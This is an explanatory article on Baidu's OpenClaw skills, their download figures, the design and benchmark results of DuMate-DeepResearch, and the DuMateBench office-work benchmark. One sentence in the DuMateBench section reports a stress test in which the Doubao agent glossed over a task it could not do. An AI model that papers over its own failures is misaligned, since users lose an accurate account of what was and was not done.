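| Skill | What an agent can do with it |
|---|---|
| Baike | Look up a person, place, object or term in Baidu's encyclopaedia |
| Scholar | Search for academic papers |
| Shopping | Look for products |
| Miaoda App Builder | Have Baidu's Miaoda service build an app |
| FaMou | Set up and run experiments that search for a better algorithm |
| Keyue (four skills) | Do marketing work for a company |

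Little is publicly known about the shopping skill, including whether it can place an order. Slightly more is known about the Keyue skills, which Baidu's Keyue unit presented as China's first OpenClaw-based "digital employee" for company marketing, according to China Electronics News. Its report did not list the four jobs the skills do.

Miaoda's skill lets a lobster create apps without writing all the code itself. If a café owner asked for a page where customers could reserve tables, for example, the agent would pass the request to Miaoda. Baidu promoted the skill as the "last mile" in earning money from a lobster, presumably because the lobster's owner could sell the apps. Nobody has published figures on such sales.

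The ClawHub account ide-rea, which publishes the search skill, also offers one for Baidu's deep-research service. According to ClawBox's *ide-rea*, the skill starts a research session, skips the service's clarifying questions, approves the outline and fetches a link to the finished report. This saves the user time but removes two chances to correct a misunderstanding before the research begins.

### Planning delivery routes with FaMou

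Suppose a bakery delivers to 40 shops with five vans and wants to drive less. The owner asks a lobster with the FaMou skills for help. One skill guides the agent through questions about the problem, such as how much each van holds and when the shops open. The agent writes the answers to `problem.md`.

The agent then prepares three more files. `init.py` holds a simple starting program, such as one that always sends a van to the nearest unvisited shop. `evaluator.py` scores a program, perhaps by running it on last month's orders and adding up the kilometres, with a penalty for each late delivery. `prompt.md` holds guidance for the search. The agent tests the files, and the starting program scores 412 kilometres a day.

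A second skill submits the experiment to FaMou and checks its progress. Evolutionary systems like FaMou make many altered versions of a program, score each one, and build further versions from the best. When the experiment ends, the agent downloads the highest-scoring version, which plans routes totalling 371 kilometres, about 10% less. The bakery can run that program again with new orders.

The result depends heavily on the scoring file. If the agent omits the vans' capacity, FaMou may pick a high-scoring program that loads half the bread into one van. The owner should therefore try the new routes on a few real days before relying on them.

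Baidu's promise that FaMou finds the "global optimum", the best possible solution, is too strong for problems like this one, though China Electronics News repeated it. A single van can visit 20 stops in about 2.4 quintillion different orders. A search can find a much better program without proving that it is the best.

### Who counted 45,000 downloads

Baidu announced 45,000 downloads of its search skill. 青山 reported that the figure came from ClawHub's public counter. Baidu also called the skill the world's most downloaded "official" search-engine skill, which limits the comparison to skills that search companies publish themselves.

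*Discover Better OpenClaw Skills*, an undated list that leaves out many popular skills, shows Baidu's skill in fifth place with 45,200 downloads. A skill for Gmail and other Google services had 117,100. A DoNews summary from 13 March put Baidu's skill at the top of ClawHub's worldwide download ranking, which can be true only within a category.

A month after the event, Baidu's skill was still among the most popular search tools. ClawSec's *Most Downloaded AI Agent Skills* (2026) ranked the whole catalogue on 16 April, and its top 50 included these search skills:

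| Search skill | Overall rank | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Multi Search Engine | 7 | 115,962 |
| Baidu Search | 15 | 78,828 |
| prismfy-search | 18 | 76,503 |
| openclaw-tavily-search | 28 | 52,760 |
| Brave Search | 30 | 50,541 |
| Tavily Search | 36 | 35,781 |

Baidu's total rose from 36,000 to 45,000 between 13 and 17 March, or about 2,250 a day. Over the next 30 days it grew by about 1,130 a day. The slowdown may be smaller than that, because some of ClawSec's counts look out of date. For example, two names that appear to belong to the same skill have different totals.

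Baidu's skill was downloaded far more than the typical one. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) examined all 65,175 skills on ClawHub in June and found a median of 515 downloads. The top 1% averaged about 20,000, and Baidu's April total was almost four times that. Xiong and Zhang treat downloads as a measure of attention rather than use, since a person can download a skill and never run it.

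ClawHub also counts installations, but it undercounts them. According to OpenClaw's *Telemetry*, the figure includes only people who are logged in when they install a skill from the command line and have not switched off reporting. It does not fall when someone removes the skill. MyClaw's *baidu web search*, a snapshot of the version from 4 March, shows 22,300 downloads and 122 installations over the skill's lifetime. It also shows 128 current installations, more than the lifetime total, so at least one of the counts must be wrong.

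The skill probably had far more than 122 users and well under 22,300. One person may download it for several computers, and automated copying can inflate the download count. DoNews reported that in the week before Baidu's event, OpenClaw's founder accused Tencent of copying ClawHub's data in bulk for its own catalogue, SkillHub.

ClawHub's counter ignores repeat downloads by the same user within an hour, but Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* (2026) describes a flaw that let people inflate the totals until OpenClaw's team fixed it in mid-March. There is no sign that anyone used the flaw to inflate the count for Baidu's skill.

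The number of searches would be a better measure for Baidu. Its servers receive every query and the key that comes with it, so the company can tell a daily user from someone who tried the skill once. It has not published those figures.

The other skills attracted less interest. Baike had 7,700 downloads on the same list that showed 45,200 for Baidu search. On skills.sh, each of the three FaMou skills has a count of one, which is probably the number of installations through that site.

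### Shen Dou's forecasts

At the March event, Shen Dou predicted that a growing supply of skills would make conventional software more fragmented. With Baidu's skills, for example, an agent can take a definition from Baike without opening the encyclopaedia's website and pass it to an app that Miaoda builds, so the user sees neither product's menus.

Only the surface of the software can be split up this way. The search skill is a page of instructions and a short script, but the web index behind it is still a large system that Baidu has to run. Accounting software would be even harder to split up, because a single payment may have to update a budget, a tax record and an approval list together. Chen Xudong, IBM's head for Greater China, made a related point six days before Baidu's event. China Electronics News quoted him as saying that investors who sold shares for fear of AI coding tools had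 underestimated how complex business software is.

Alibaba was also rebuilding software for agents, but it wanted to keep the parts on one platform. Chen Hang, DingTalk's founder, said his team had broken the app up and rebuilt it with AI. The new version includes a file system that lets an agent change a small part of a document, which saves tokens. Alibaba planned to add skills from Taobao, Alipay and its other businesses to the same platform. Software could therefore become more fragmented for users while a few companies still own most of it.

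Shen also predicted that data from people's use of OpenClaw would improve the models. Agent records are useful for training because they often show whether an action worked. If a model sends a wrongly formatted command, gets an error and then corrects the command, the record contains both the mistake and the solution. By contrast, a chatbot's wrong answer may get no reply to show that it was wrong.

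Baidu may not get the data. When a user runs OpenClaw at home with DeepSeek's own service as the base model, DeepSeek receives the context and Baidu receives only the search queries. A reworded second query suggests that the first results were poor, but Baidu does not learn whether the user liked the final answer. It could collect much more from DuClaw and DuMate, where it runs more of the system. DuMateBench shows that such records are useful for evaluation, but no public result shows that they have improved a model.

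### Why sell searches to agents

青山 reported that Shen called search important infrastructure for agents. A base model needs search to learn about anything that happened after its training, and an agent can make many more searches than a person. Where someone choosing a hotel might type two queries, an agent could search separately for prices, reviews, transport and nearby building work.

The skill also brings Baidu new cloud customers, because users have to register with its cloud platform to get an API key. The platform also sells access to models and servers, which a lobster owner who came for search may later buy. Other companies were already charging for skills. The photo-software company Meitu released eight image skills for OpenClaw on 24 March and billed users for each call, according to DoNews.

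Advertisements pay for ordinary web search, but agents do not look at them. Baidu's server sends the agent a list of results, and the user reads only the agent's summary. Baidu can therefore lose a chance to show an advertisement each time an agent searches in place of a person.

Charging for queries could replace the lost advertising income. Suppose a person makes two searches for a task and sees advertisements that earn Baidu 10 fen (0.1 yuan). If an agent makes ten searches for the same task, Baidu could earn the same amount by charging one fen per search. But it would have to process five times as many queries, and a light user who stayed within the 100 free searches a day would pay nothing.

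Competition limits what Baidu can charge. Dissatisfied users can install a skill for Brave, Tavily or another search service, and one skill on the same list uses DuckDuckGo without a key. Baidu's strongest advantage is its coverage of Chinese-language pages, which matters less to people who search mostly in English.

Website owners face the same loss of visitors. Discourse (2026), a company that makes forum software, warned that agents now read forums for people who "might never click through". One forum owner asked in reply why he should let AI programs flood his server. If enough owners block agents, or stop publishing because nobody visits, Baidu will have less to sell. It could instead add paid results to those it sends agents, but users might then trust the agents' recommendations less.

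### A forum where only agents may post

On 13 March, 抓虾吧 (roughly "lobster-catching bar") opened on Baidu's large discussion site, Tieba, as a forum where only AI agents may post. DoNews reported that by 30 March the forum had 40,000 followers and people were publicly debating the ban on human posts. They disagreed over whether AI agents should run their own community and whether conversation there counted as genuine social contact. Baidu's customer service replied that it would follow up.

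The rule is hard to enforce meaningfully because other members cannot easily tell whether a post's ideas came from the agent or its owner. A person can tell their lobster exactly what to write, or give it a general instruction to join in and let it post all day without reading any of the posts.

The forum suits an advertising business better than the search skill does. Agents write the posts, but many of the 40,000 followers are presumably people, who can see advertisements. The forum may make Baidu's search results worse if it fills with machine-written text that other agents then retrieve as information. An earlier version of the search skill, also listed on skills.sh, let an agent exclude particular websites from its results, and Baidu gave Tieba as the example of a site to block.

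## How DuMate carries out a research task

DuMate also relies on Baidu's search engine for its longest jobs, in which a user asks an open question and gets back a report with citations. Software companies call this deep research. 青山 reported in May that DuMate has two skills for this work. Deep Search finds information, and Deep Research adds several rounds of reasoning and writes a report from the results. Yan and colleagues published a technical report on the research system, DuMate-DeepResearch, on 5 June 2026.

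An ordinary agent loop chooses one step at a time. That is enough to find a bill in a folder, but a research question can need dozens of searches that depend on each other. Yan and colleagues argue that an agent without an overall plan tends to either keep exploring or stop too early, and that one failed search can disrupt every step after it. Their system plans the whole task and revises the plan as evidence comes in.

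### The parts of the system

Suppose the owner of a bakery in Harbin, where winters are very cold, asks whether to replace five diesel vans with electric ones next year.

The question first goes to the Router, which turns it into a structured record of the topic and its details. If essential information is missing, such as how far the vans drive each day, the Router can prompt the owner for it.

The Planner then breaks the question into sub-tasks, chooses a tool for each and fills in the tool's settings. Its instructions require exact dates, so "next year" becomes 2027.

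The Execution Module carries out the Planner's choices and does not set strategy. It can call a tool directly or use a language model to merge and cross-check evidence the system already has. It can also pass a sub-task to a Search Agent or the Writer. A Search Agent handles an open-ended search, rewording its queries until it has enough material. The Writer drafts an outline early in the task and the full report at the end.

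The tools include web search, a crawler that reads pages at known addresses, a browser, a sandbox and a renderer. Baidu Search supplies most of the material. The system stores each result as an evidence record, with the web address, a short summary and the date if there is one. The Writer's text becomes a "pivot report", which the renderer can convert into a document, a web page or slides.

### The research state and the algorithm

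Yan and colleagues describe the task at any moment as a research state with four parts:

sₜ = (z, pₜ, eₜ, ρₜ)

The small t counts cycles of planning and searching, starting from 0. Two more symbols describe what happens within a cycle.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the bakery example |
|---|---|---|
| z | The fixed context: the topic x and the report's outline O | Diesel or electric vans, in five chapters |
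| pₜ | The current plan | Searches for prices, winter range and charging, then the report |
| eₜ | All the evidence so far | Price lists, electricity tariffs |
| ρₜ | The current guidance, in the form of marking criteria | "Look for range measured in winter" |
| aₜ | The actions that the Planner chooses for this cycle | Start the first searches |
| Δeₜ | The new evidence that these actions bring back | Two price lists |

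Each cycle turns the current state into the next one:

sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ, Δeₜ)

The update rule T takes the old state, the actions and the new evidence, and returns a state with more evidence, a revised plan and new guidance. The context z stays the same. Language models carry out most of the update, so nobody could calculate the next state from the formula, which only specifies which information goes into each step.

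The main algorithm has eleven lines:

1. The Router turns the user's question into the topic x.
2. The Writer drafts the outline O from a first, broad search. The topic and the outline form z.
3. The system makes a first plan p₀ and first guidance ρ₀, with the evidence e₀ still empty.
4. Together these form the starting state s₀, and the cycle counter t starts at 0.
5. A loop begins. It repeats until t passes a maximum or the stopping test succeeds.
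6. The Planner chooses the actions aₜ.
7. The Execution Module carries them out and collects Δeₜ.
8. The update rule T produces the state sₜ₊₁.
9. The counter t goes up by one.
10. The loop ends here and returns to line 5 for the next check.
11. The Writer produces the report from the topic, the outline, the evidence and the lasting part of the guidance.

The second line of the algorithm uses evidence from a broad search that the algorithm omits, but one of the published cases includes it. For a question about how low-code tools affect software development, the Planner first ran two broad searches. The Writer drafted an eight-chapter outline from the results, and then the Planner drew up 14 more specific sub-tasks.

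The loop can stop for four reasons: no sub-task is ready to run, the Planner chooses to write the report, the latest guidance lists no remaining gap, or the system reaches its maximum number of cycles, which was 15 in Baidu's tests. Two of these depend on a model's judgement that the evidence is sufficient, and that judgement can miss an unknown gap. For example, if Harbin were about to restrict diesel vans and no search had covered it, the guidance would probably not list the restriction as missing.

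### A plan that changes

The plan is a directed acyclic graph. Each sub-task is a point, and an arrow from one to another means that the second can't start until the first is finished. The arrows can't form a circle, because then none of the sub-tasks in it could start.

Each sub-task v has a marker χ(v), which is 0 before it runs and 1 afterwards. The system may start only the sub-tasks in the ready frontier:

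Fₜ = { v : χ(v) = 0, and χ(u) = 1 for every u that v depends on }

A sub-task that has not yet run is ready once everything it depends on has run. Ready sub-tasks can run at the same time. Before any tool starts, a separate check can send the proposed actions back to the Planner for revision, up to a fixed number of times.

After each cycle, the Planner can add sub-tasks, drop unpromising ones or change the dependencies between them. Finished sub-tasks stay in the graph, so the system does not repeat them. Under its instructions, the Planner should keep the plan stable unless a sub-task failed, a chapter lacks evidence, sources conflict, the user changed the request, or a newly discovered gap would noticeably weaken the report. It should also not add sub-tasks merely to look more thorough.

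The plan revisions in the published cases are modest. For a question about when new kinds of car powertrain become commercially viable, the Planner started 11 searches at once. It rated one only "adequate" because figures for Hongqi, Lantu and Toyota's Mirai were missing, and it left those figures for a later search. That task took three plan iterations, the low-code task took two, and a question about manufacturing hollow motor shafts took 11. Yan and colleagues attribute the higher count to the difficulty of finding material.

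### Search agents inside the research agent

Each Search Agent has its own Router, Planner and Execution Module, so it runs a small version of the same loop. It can call search tools but cannot start further agents, which limits the system to two levels.

In the motor-shaft case, one Search Agent ran six rounds and made more than 40 queries. It started with broad phrases about shafts in electric cars, then searched for manufacturing methods, then BYD and Tesla by name, and finally technical standards. The outer Planner received only a list of evidence and a summary, so dead links and irrelevant pages took up no space in its context. If a Search Agent fails, the outer Planner can start another one or change the plan.

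The summary is also a weak point. If a page gives an electric van's range with the heater off and the Search Agent leaves out that condition, nothing in the summary shows the outer Planner that anything is missing.

### Marking criteria as instructions

DuMate writes its own rubric, a list of marking criteria, for each question and puts it in the models' context while they plan, search and write. Researchers usually apply a rubric to a finished text. Each of DuMate's criteria has a name, a description and an instruction instead of a score.

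The guidance ρₜ has two parts. The persistent rubric, ρᵖ, comes from the topic and the outline and does not change during the task. The ephemeral rubric, ρᵉₜ, is a short list of current gaps, which the system rewrites after every cycle:

ρₜ = (ρᵖ, ρᵉₜ)

At the outer level, the persistent rubric has four to six criteria and the ephemeral rubric has two to four. The ephemeral rubric prioritizes chapters with no evidence, then thin chapters, then conflicts between sources. The Planner receives both rubrics, but the Writer receives only the persistent one, so its instructions stay the same while it writes.

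In the low-code case, one criterion required the system to compare vendors' efficiency claims with outside research and practical tests. The finished report treated an improvement of 300 to 500% as the upper limit of vendors' claims and warned that a typical company would gain less. This caution fits the criterion, but one example cannot show whether the criterion made the Writer more careful.

Other researchers use rubrics during training. *Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewards each step of a research run for the new support it adds to a rubric criterion, so a search that turns up the same facts again earns nothing. DuMate's rubrics change only what the model reads, not the model itself, so Baidu can replace the base model without training the new one on rubrics.

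### Two cycles for the bakery

The following run illustrates the method and is not a record of DuMate's output. The Writer has already drafted an outline with chapters on prices, running costs, winter range, charging and a recommendation. The first plan, p₀, has four sub-tasks:

- A: find the prices and running costs of electric vans.
- B: find winter range tests from Harbin.
- C: find out about charging in the city.
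- D: write the report, after A, B and C.

In cycle 0, the Planner starts A, B and C, which form the ready frontier because they depend on no other tasks. A returns price lists. C returns electricity tariffs and, by chance, a news item about a planned daytime ban on diesel vans in the city centre. B fails because its Search Agent finds only manufacturers' summer figures and two dead links after ten rounds of queries.

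The new evidence, Δe₀, contains prices, tariffs, the news item and a note that B found no winter test. The system adds it to e₀ to form e₁. It then writes an ephemeral rubric that lists two gaps in the evidence: range in severe cold, and whether the ban would apply to the bakery.

The Planner now changes the plan. B has run, so it stays in the graph even though it failed. The Planner adds E, a search for winter tests in other cold places, and F, a search for the official text of the ban. It also makes the report wait for E and F.

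In **cycle 1**, E and F are ready and run together. E finds a Norwegian test in which electric vans lost a third of their range at −20°C. F finds the official notice, which exempts vans as small as the bakery's. The system adds both results to the evidence. The next ephemeral rubric lists no gaps, so the loop stops and the Writer starts the report.

The outline did not change with the plan, so it still has no chapter on driving restrictions, and the Writer has to fit the ban and the exemption into another chapter. This could matter more if the ban applied, because the ban might then decide the whole question. The delivery company Meituan built a research system with a similar constraint, and its *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) lists the fixed agenda among the design's limitations.

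### The scores on DeepResearch Bench

Yan and colleagues tested the system on two public benchmarks. One of them, *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), contains 100 research tasks in 22 fields, half in Chinese and half in English. Specialists with at least five years' experience wrote the tasks, and the mix of fields follows that of 44,019 real user questions.

A language model grades each report for comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability, with criteria and weights that it sets for each task. It also grades a reference report that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research wrote in about April 2025. The final score is:

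100 × (report's grade) ÷ (report's grade + reference's grade)

A score of 50 means that the report is as good as the reference, so DuMate's average of 58.03 is not the percentage of facts it got right. If the reference earned 6 points out of 10, 58.03 would correspond to 8.3 points for DuMate. ZTE Nebula DeepResearch, in second place with 57.27, would have 8.0.

DeepResearch Bench II has 132 tasks and 9,430 criteria, drawn from articles by human experts, that a report either meets or misses. Experts spent more than 400 hours reviewing the criteria. A report loses a point on a criterion if it cites the blocked source article to support its answer. DuMate's score of 61.95 means its reports met about 62% of the criteria, or roughly 44 of the 71 in an average task.

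| System | DeepResearch Bench | DeepResearch Bench II |
|---|---|---|
| DuMate-DeepResearch | 58.03 | 61.95 |
| ZTE Nebula DeepResearch | 57.27 | Not listed |
| iFlow-Researcher | 57.08 | 59.91 |
| Xiaoyi DeepResearch 6.0 | 57.00 | 58.72 |
| NVIDIA-AIQ | 55.95 | 54.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 49.71 | 41.98 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 46.45 | 45.40 |

DuMate did best at finding and analysing information. It led the first benchmark in comprehensiveness and insight, and the second in information recall and analysis. It ranked eighth of the 13 systems in presentation on the second benchmark.

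DuMate's lead over ZTE is less than a point, which is too small to be strong evidence that DuMate is better. Yan and colleagues averaged three runs for DuMate but did not report how much the runs varied. The automatic judge is also imprecise. The benchmark's GitHub page, *DeepResearch Bench*, reports that the current judge, GPT-5.5, preferred the same report as human experts in 73% of comparisons. That check used reports from only four research agents, and the four that Du and colleagues tested in 2025 had scores between about 40 and 49. Agreement on systems that differ so much does not show that the judge can tell apart two systems that score within a point of each other.

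The lead over iFlow-Researcher on the second benchmark is larger, but it is only one or two more criteria met per report. The scoring also somewhat favours longer reports, which have more chances to include a required fact. A report can meet a criterion even if other parts of it are wrong.

### Which parts of the design help

Yan and colleagues ran two kinds of removal and replacement tests on the first benchmark.

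| Version of DuMate-DeepResearch | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 58.03 |
| No rubrics while writing the report | 57.61 |
| No rubrics at any stage | 57.53 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro writes the report | 57.21 |
| GLM 5.1 writes the report | 56.69 |
| Qwen-3.7 Max writes the report | 55.55 |
| MiniMax-M3 writes the report | 55.21 |

Removing all the rubrics lowered DuMate's overall score by only half a point, and it would still have ranked first. Nearly all of the drop came from removing them from the writing stage. When the researchers also removed them from planning and searching, the overall score fell by another 0.08, but insight, instruction-following and readability rose slightly. These changes are probably noise. The rubrics may still have saved money by stopping searches earlier, but the tests did not measure that.

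Replacing the default model that writes the final report mattered much more, lowering the score by up to 2.8 points. Yan and colleagues do not name the default model. The replacement changed only the last stage, so the differences came from how well each model turned the same kind of evidence into a long report.

They did not test DuMate without the graph or the inner Search Agents, so there is no direct evidence that either improves its reports. Tests of Meituan's system, which also plans a report and then gives each section to a separate researcher, offer some indirect support. In the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, replacing these researchers with a single one lowered the score on a subset of DeepResearch Bench II from 48.68 to 45.64. Moving an older LongCat model from a simple research loop to the full harness raised its score on the whole benchmark from 33.13 to 48.68. Splitting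 up research therefore seems useful, but these results do not show that a changing graph is better than Meituan's fixed plan.

### What a report costs

Baidu has not published the running time, token use or price of a research task, but the settings give a rough idea of its scale. A Search Agent can run up to ten rounds, with up to three queries per round and three results per query, for a total of 30 queries and 90 results. In the motor-shaft case, the agent exceeded the per-round limit by running nine queries in one round, probably because the limit applies to each search call and the agent made three calls.

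The low-code task used 13 searches. If each search made 30 queries, the task would have made 390, almost four times the daily free allowance of Baidu's search skill. Meituan limits its own system to 600 model calls, about a million output tokens, 500 searches and 500 page reads per task. A typical task may use much less, but deep research is still far more expensive than a chatbot's answer.

The resulting reports are very long. The one on motor shafts has 68,000 words in 71 sections, and the powertrain report has 261,000 Chinese characters. At 240 words a minute, the motor-shaft report would take almost five hours to read, and an owner deciding about five vans would probably prefer a three-page report.

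Yan and colleagues list no limitations for the system, but they plan further tests on live questions and non-text material. Their two benchmarks leave out much of DuMate's work, which Niu and colleagues test with mixed office tasks.

### How the scores compare with later systems

青山 reported DuMate's first-place score of 58.03 on 8 May 2026. Three days later, *DeepResearch Bench* announced that GPT-5.5 would replace its judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google was about to retire. From June, only the leaderboard using the new judge remained open to entries.

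By 14 September, the highest score on that leaderboard was 55.99, from ATH-Voicepica-DeepResearch, and DuMate was not on it. Meituan also tested several products with the new judge:

| System in September 2026 | DeepResearch Bench | DeepResearch Bench II |
|---|---|---|
| LongCat-DeepResearch | 55.25 | 51.35 |
| ChatGPT, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.95 | 47.16 |
| Claude, with Opus 5 | 53.43 | 48.18 |
| Gemini, with Gemini 3.7 Flash | 50.21 | 46.72 |

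These figures are lower than DuMate's, but they do not prove DuMate is better. On the first benchmark, Cellcog-Max scored 56.67 in Baidu's comparison and 55.78 on the new leaderboard. If DuMate lost as much, it would score about 57.1 and still be first. On the second benchmark, five older systems lost between 2 and 5 points when the organisers regraded their reports with GPT-5.5, this time without images. A similar loss would leave DuMate between 57 and 60, well ahead of LongCat. Both estimates assume the new judge would treat DuMate like the other systems, and no DuMate result with the new judge has appeared to confirm this.

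Newer base models still need the harness. Zhu and colleagues gave five recent models, including Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8, only a search tool and a page reader. The models scored between 44.5 and 48.8 on the first benchmark, below every elaborate system near the top of either leaderboard.

### What an audit can establish

Yan and colleagues call their system auditable because it records how it produced each report, including the Router's version of the question, the Planner's decisions, the tool calls and the evidence. This record could show the bakery owner that the search for Harbin tests failed and that the winter range figure came from Norway.

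The log could not show that the Norwegian figure applies to the bakery. The test may have used larger vans with bigger batteries, or kept the heater off, so the advice to buy electric vans could be wrong even if every step in the log is correct. To check, the owner needs to read the test and compare its conditions with the bakery's routes.

The Planner's explanations need similar caution. In the powertrain case, it rated several searches "HIGH". The log shows that the model gave this rating, but not whether the evidence justified it. A model's written reason for a choice may also differ from what led to it. Baidu published only excerpts of the Planner's instructions, so outside auditors cannot check its decisions against the full text.

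*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed and Banerjee, 2026) proposes a stricter standard, that a reader can trace each claim to the passage that supports it. It suggests measuring how many claims have a source, whether the sources support them, whether the report discloses conflicting evidence, and how much effort checking takes.

DuMate's record on the first measure is uneven. Yan and colleagues write that most evidence-backed claims link to a web page. But the motor-shaft report has 21 citations, about one per 3,200 words. Even if it cites some sources many times, long passages may have no link. The low-code report is easier to trace, with 114 citations in 151,000 Chinese characters.

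Nobody has published figures on whether DuMate's citations support its claims. DeepResearch Bench tests this separately by having a model open each cited page and look for the claim, but Yan and colleagues report no results from that test. The 58.03 score doesn't measure citation support, because the benchmark cleans up the citations before it grades a report's quality. In 2025 Du and colleagues tested four research agents. Gemini's had the best overall score, but about 19% of its citations did not support the claim, compared with about 10% for Perplexity's, which scored lower overall. A citation that passes the test can still mislead, since the cited page may be wrong.

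Some evidence suggests that DuMate points out conflicts between its sources. The low-code report gives two estimates of the size of the Chinese market, 40.3 billion yuan from the research firm IDC and 131 billion from Gartner, and explains that Gartner counted a broader group of products.

The effort of checking may be the biggest obstacle. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a paper on AI systems for scientific research, describes an experiment in which AI auditors looked for errors in 50 claims from each of three research agents. They had the agents' records but still missed some errors. The researchers concluded that a record also has to make the relevant evidence easy to find and to distinguish from similar material. For the bakery, a link from the winter range figure to the exact paragraph in the Norwegian test would be more useful than a complete log of several hundred searches.

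## Tests of DuMate on office work

Niu and colleagues published DuMateBench, a benchmark of 200 tasks drawn from DuMate users' sessions, on 27 August 2026. Most of the tasks require finished files, such as reports, workbooks or slides. The researchers ran DuMate, OpenClaw and three other agents on all 200 tasks. DuMate came first on the benchmark, which Baidu staff had helped to write.

### From a user's session to a test task

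The researchers kept the parts of each session that the user could see (the messages, the agent's replies and the files) and removed the hidden record of tool calls. They then chose one request from each session as the task, with help from Claude Opus 4.8.

The researchers cut the session off just before the user first made the chosen request. Suppose a user uploads a price list, has DuMate clean it up, and then asks for a chart of the five largest increases. Two messages later, the user adds that the bars should be blue. If the chart is the chosen request, the cleaned price list stays in the test because it existed before the cut-off. The researchers remove the chart and everything else DuMate produced after the cut-off, since another agent could copy it. They add the blue bars to the instruction because the user wanted them.

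If DuMate later overwrote the price list, the test needs the earlier version. The researchers restored overwritten files where they could, again with the model's help, and dropped the task if an essential version was lost.

Human reviewers compared each task with the original session. They kept a task only if its instruction matched the user's request and added nothing, its files were sufficient for the job, and it contained no trace of DuMate's solution and no private or dangerous material.

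The reviewers also removed ambiguous and unsolvable requests, which real users do make, so DuMateBench does not show how agents differ in handling them. In a stress test of five Chinese agents, Tencent's WorkBuddy said that it could not do something, while Doubao glossed over the difficulty, according to 钛媒体's *给五款国产Agent上了压力测试，WorkBuddy直言"做不到"，豆包却在“打圆场*.

Descriptions of the test's contents differ. The paper's abstract lists 8 broad scenarios and 17 finer categories, but the paper's breakdown lists 5 and 14. TechNode's *Baidu launches DuMateBench benchmark for real-world AI agent delivery* (2026) reported more than 200 tasks in six categories. The dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists 15 capabilities. The researchers probably revised the collection late and did not update every description. They mention excluding eight tasks before the final evaluation,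 so there were once 208.

### Missing tools, failing networks and stray files

Each agent works in a fresh sandbox with two processors and 8 GB of memory, and has up to 30 minutes per task. The researchers added three kinds of problems that office users also face.

The sandbox has general-purpose tools but often lacks the software for a particular job. An agent that has to produce a Word document may first need to find and install a software library that can write one.

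At the start of a task, the sandbox also has three network faults, each lasting eight seconds. It cannot look up web addresses, it loses and delays data, and it cannot reach certain destinations. Every 45 seconds after that, a program may repeat each fault, with probabilities of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.25, respectively. The chance of at least one new fault each time is therefore 1 − (0.65 × 0.55 × 0.75), or about 73%. These later faults last at most ten seconds, so an agent can usually get through by waiting and trying again. The faults do not affect the agent's connection to its base model.

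The folders keep the clutter from the original sessions, including old drafts, temporary notes and files from unrelated jobs. In a separate experiment, the researchers added more clutter to see how much it hurt each agent's performance.

### How one task is marked

In one task that Hugging Face describes in detail, the agent receives a list of education programmes run jointly by Chinese and foreign institutions. It has to look up each programme's details, write a crawler that can resume after an interruption, and put the results in an Excel workbook. It must save the workbook and the crawler's code under exact names in two different folders.

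A program first runs a set of yes-or-no checks, on average 6.29 per task. About 93% of all the checks ask whether a file exists, has a valid format or contains required content. The share that the agent passes is P. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview then grades the files from 0 to 4 on several weighted criteria, and the average over all the files, as a fraction of full marks, is J. The final score is:

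F = 0.3P + 0.7J

Suppose the education task has six checks and the agent passes five, because the workbook lacks a required column. P is then 0.833. Gemini gives the workbook 3 for completeness, 4 for correctness and 2 for readability, with weights of 50%, 30% and 20%. The weighted score is 3.1 out of 4, or 0.775. If the crawler scores 0.8, J is 0.788 and the final score is 0.80.

Language models drafted the checks and criteria, and people reviewed them. The researchers fixed the criteria before grading any agent's work, so nobody could adjust them to suit a particular result. Gemini's grades make up 70% of the score, but the researchers don't report any comparison of them with human grades.

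### The harness and the base model

Niu and colleagues ran every agent with every model to separate the harness's effect from the base model's. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, OpenCode is an open-source one, and Hermes comes from the American company Nous Research.

| Agent | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuMate | 0.8145 | 0.8548 | 0.8046 | 0.8350 |
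| Hermes | 0.8044 | 0.8181 | 0.7525 | 0.8223 |
| Claude Code | 0.7830 | 0.8139 | 0.6674 | 0.8052 |
| OpenCode | 0.6906 | 0.7982 | 0.7761 | 0.8017 |
| OpenClaw | 0.7797 | 0.5821 | 0.7253 | 0.7887 |

DuMate had the highest final score with all four models. It led the next-best agent by 1.01 points out of 100 with GPT-5.5, 1.27 with DeepSeek, 2.85 with GLM and 3.67 with Opus. However, OpenCode passed slightly more checks than DuMate when both used DeepSeek.

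In this test, the choice of agent mattered more than the choice among these models. The best and worst agents are 10.8 points apart when their scores are averaged over the four models, compared with 6.5 points between the best and worst models when averaged over the five agents. A wider range of models would change the result, because all four are strong and a small model would do far worse.

These averages don't show how much scores differed between combinations of harness and model. DuMate's scores varied by only about 5 points across models, from 0.8046 to 0.8548. OpenClaw's varied by almost 21, from 0.5821 to 0.7887, and it scored lowest with Opus, the model with which DuMate scored highest. If the effects of harness and model were additive, OpenClaw with Opus would have scored about 0.72, almost 14 points more than it did.

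OpenClaw passed only 61% of the checks with Opus, compared with 77 to 83% with the other models, and its Opus runs were short. The paper does not explain this result. A fault in the connection between OpenClaw and Opus seems more likely than a general weakness in either. On another test, PinchBench, the slightly older Opus 4.7 was among the best models inside OpenClaw. If a technical problem stopped many of the runs early, the table understates what OpenClaw can do with Opus.

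One bad combination of agent and model can also distort a ranking of models. Across all five agents, DeepSeek has the highest average and Opus comes third. With OpenClaw excluded, Opus ranks first, narrowly ahead of DeepSeek.

For a company that can use only Chinese models, the most relevant result is DuMate's score with DeepSeek, which was only 2 points below its score with Opus and higher than any other agent's score with any model. But someone who already uses Hermes with DeepSeek would gain little by switching to DuMate, since the difference was 1.27 points.

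The paper gives no margins of error and reports no repeated runs, so chance could account for the smaller leads. If the difference between two agents' scores on a task had a standard deviation of 20 points, the average difference over 200 tasks would have a standard error of 1.4 points, which is larger than DuMate's leads with GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek. DuMate's first place with all four models is stronger evidence than any single lead, but the four results are not independent, because they use the same tasks and any that happen to suit DuMate would help it with every model.

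### A high average with unfinished tasks

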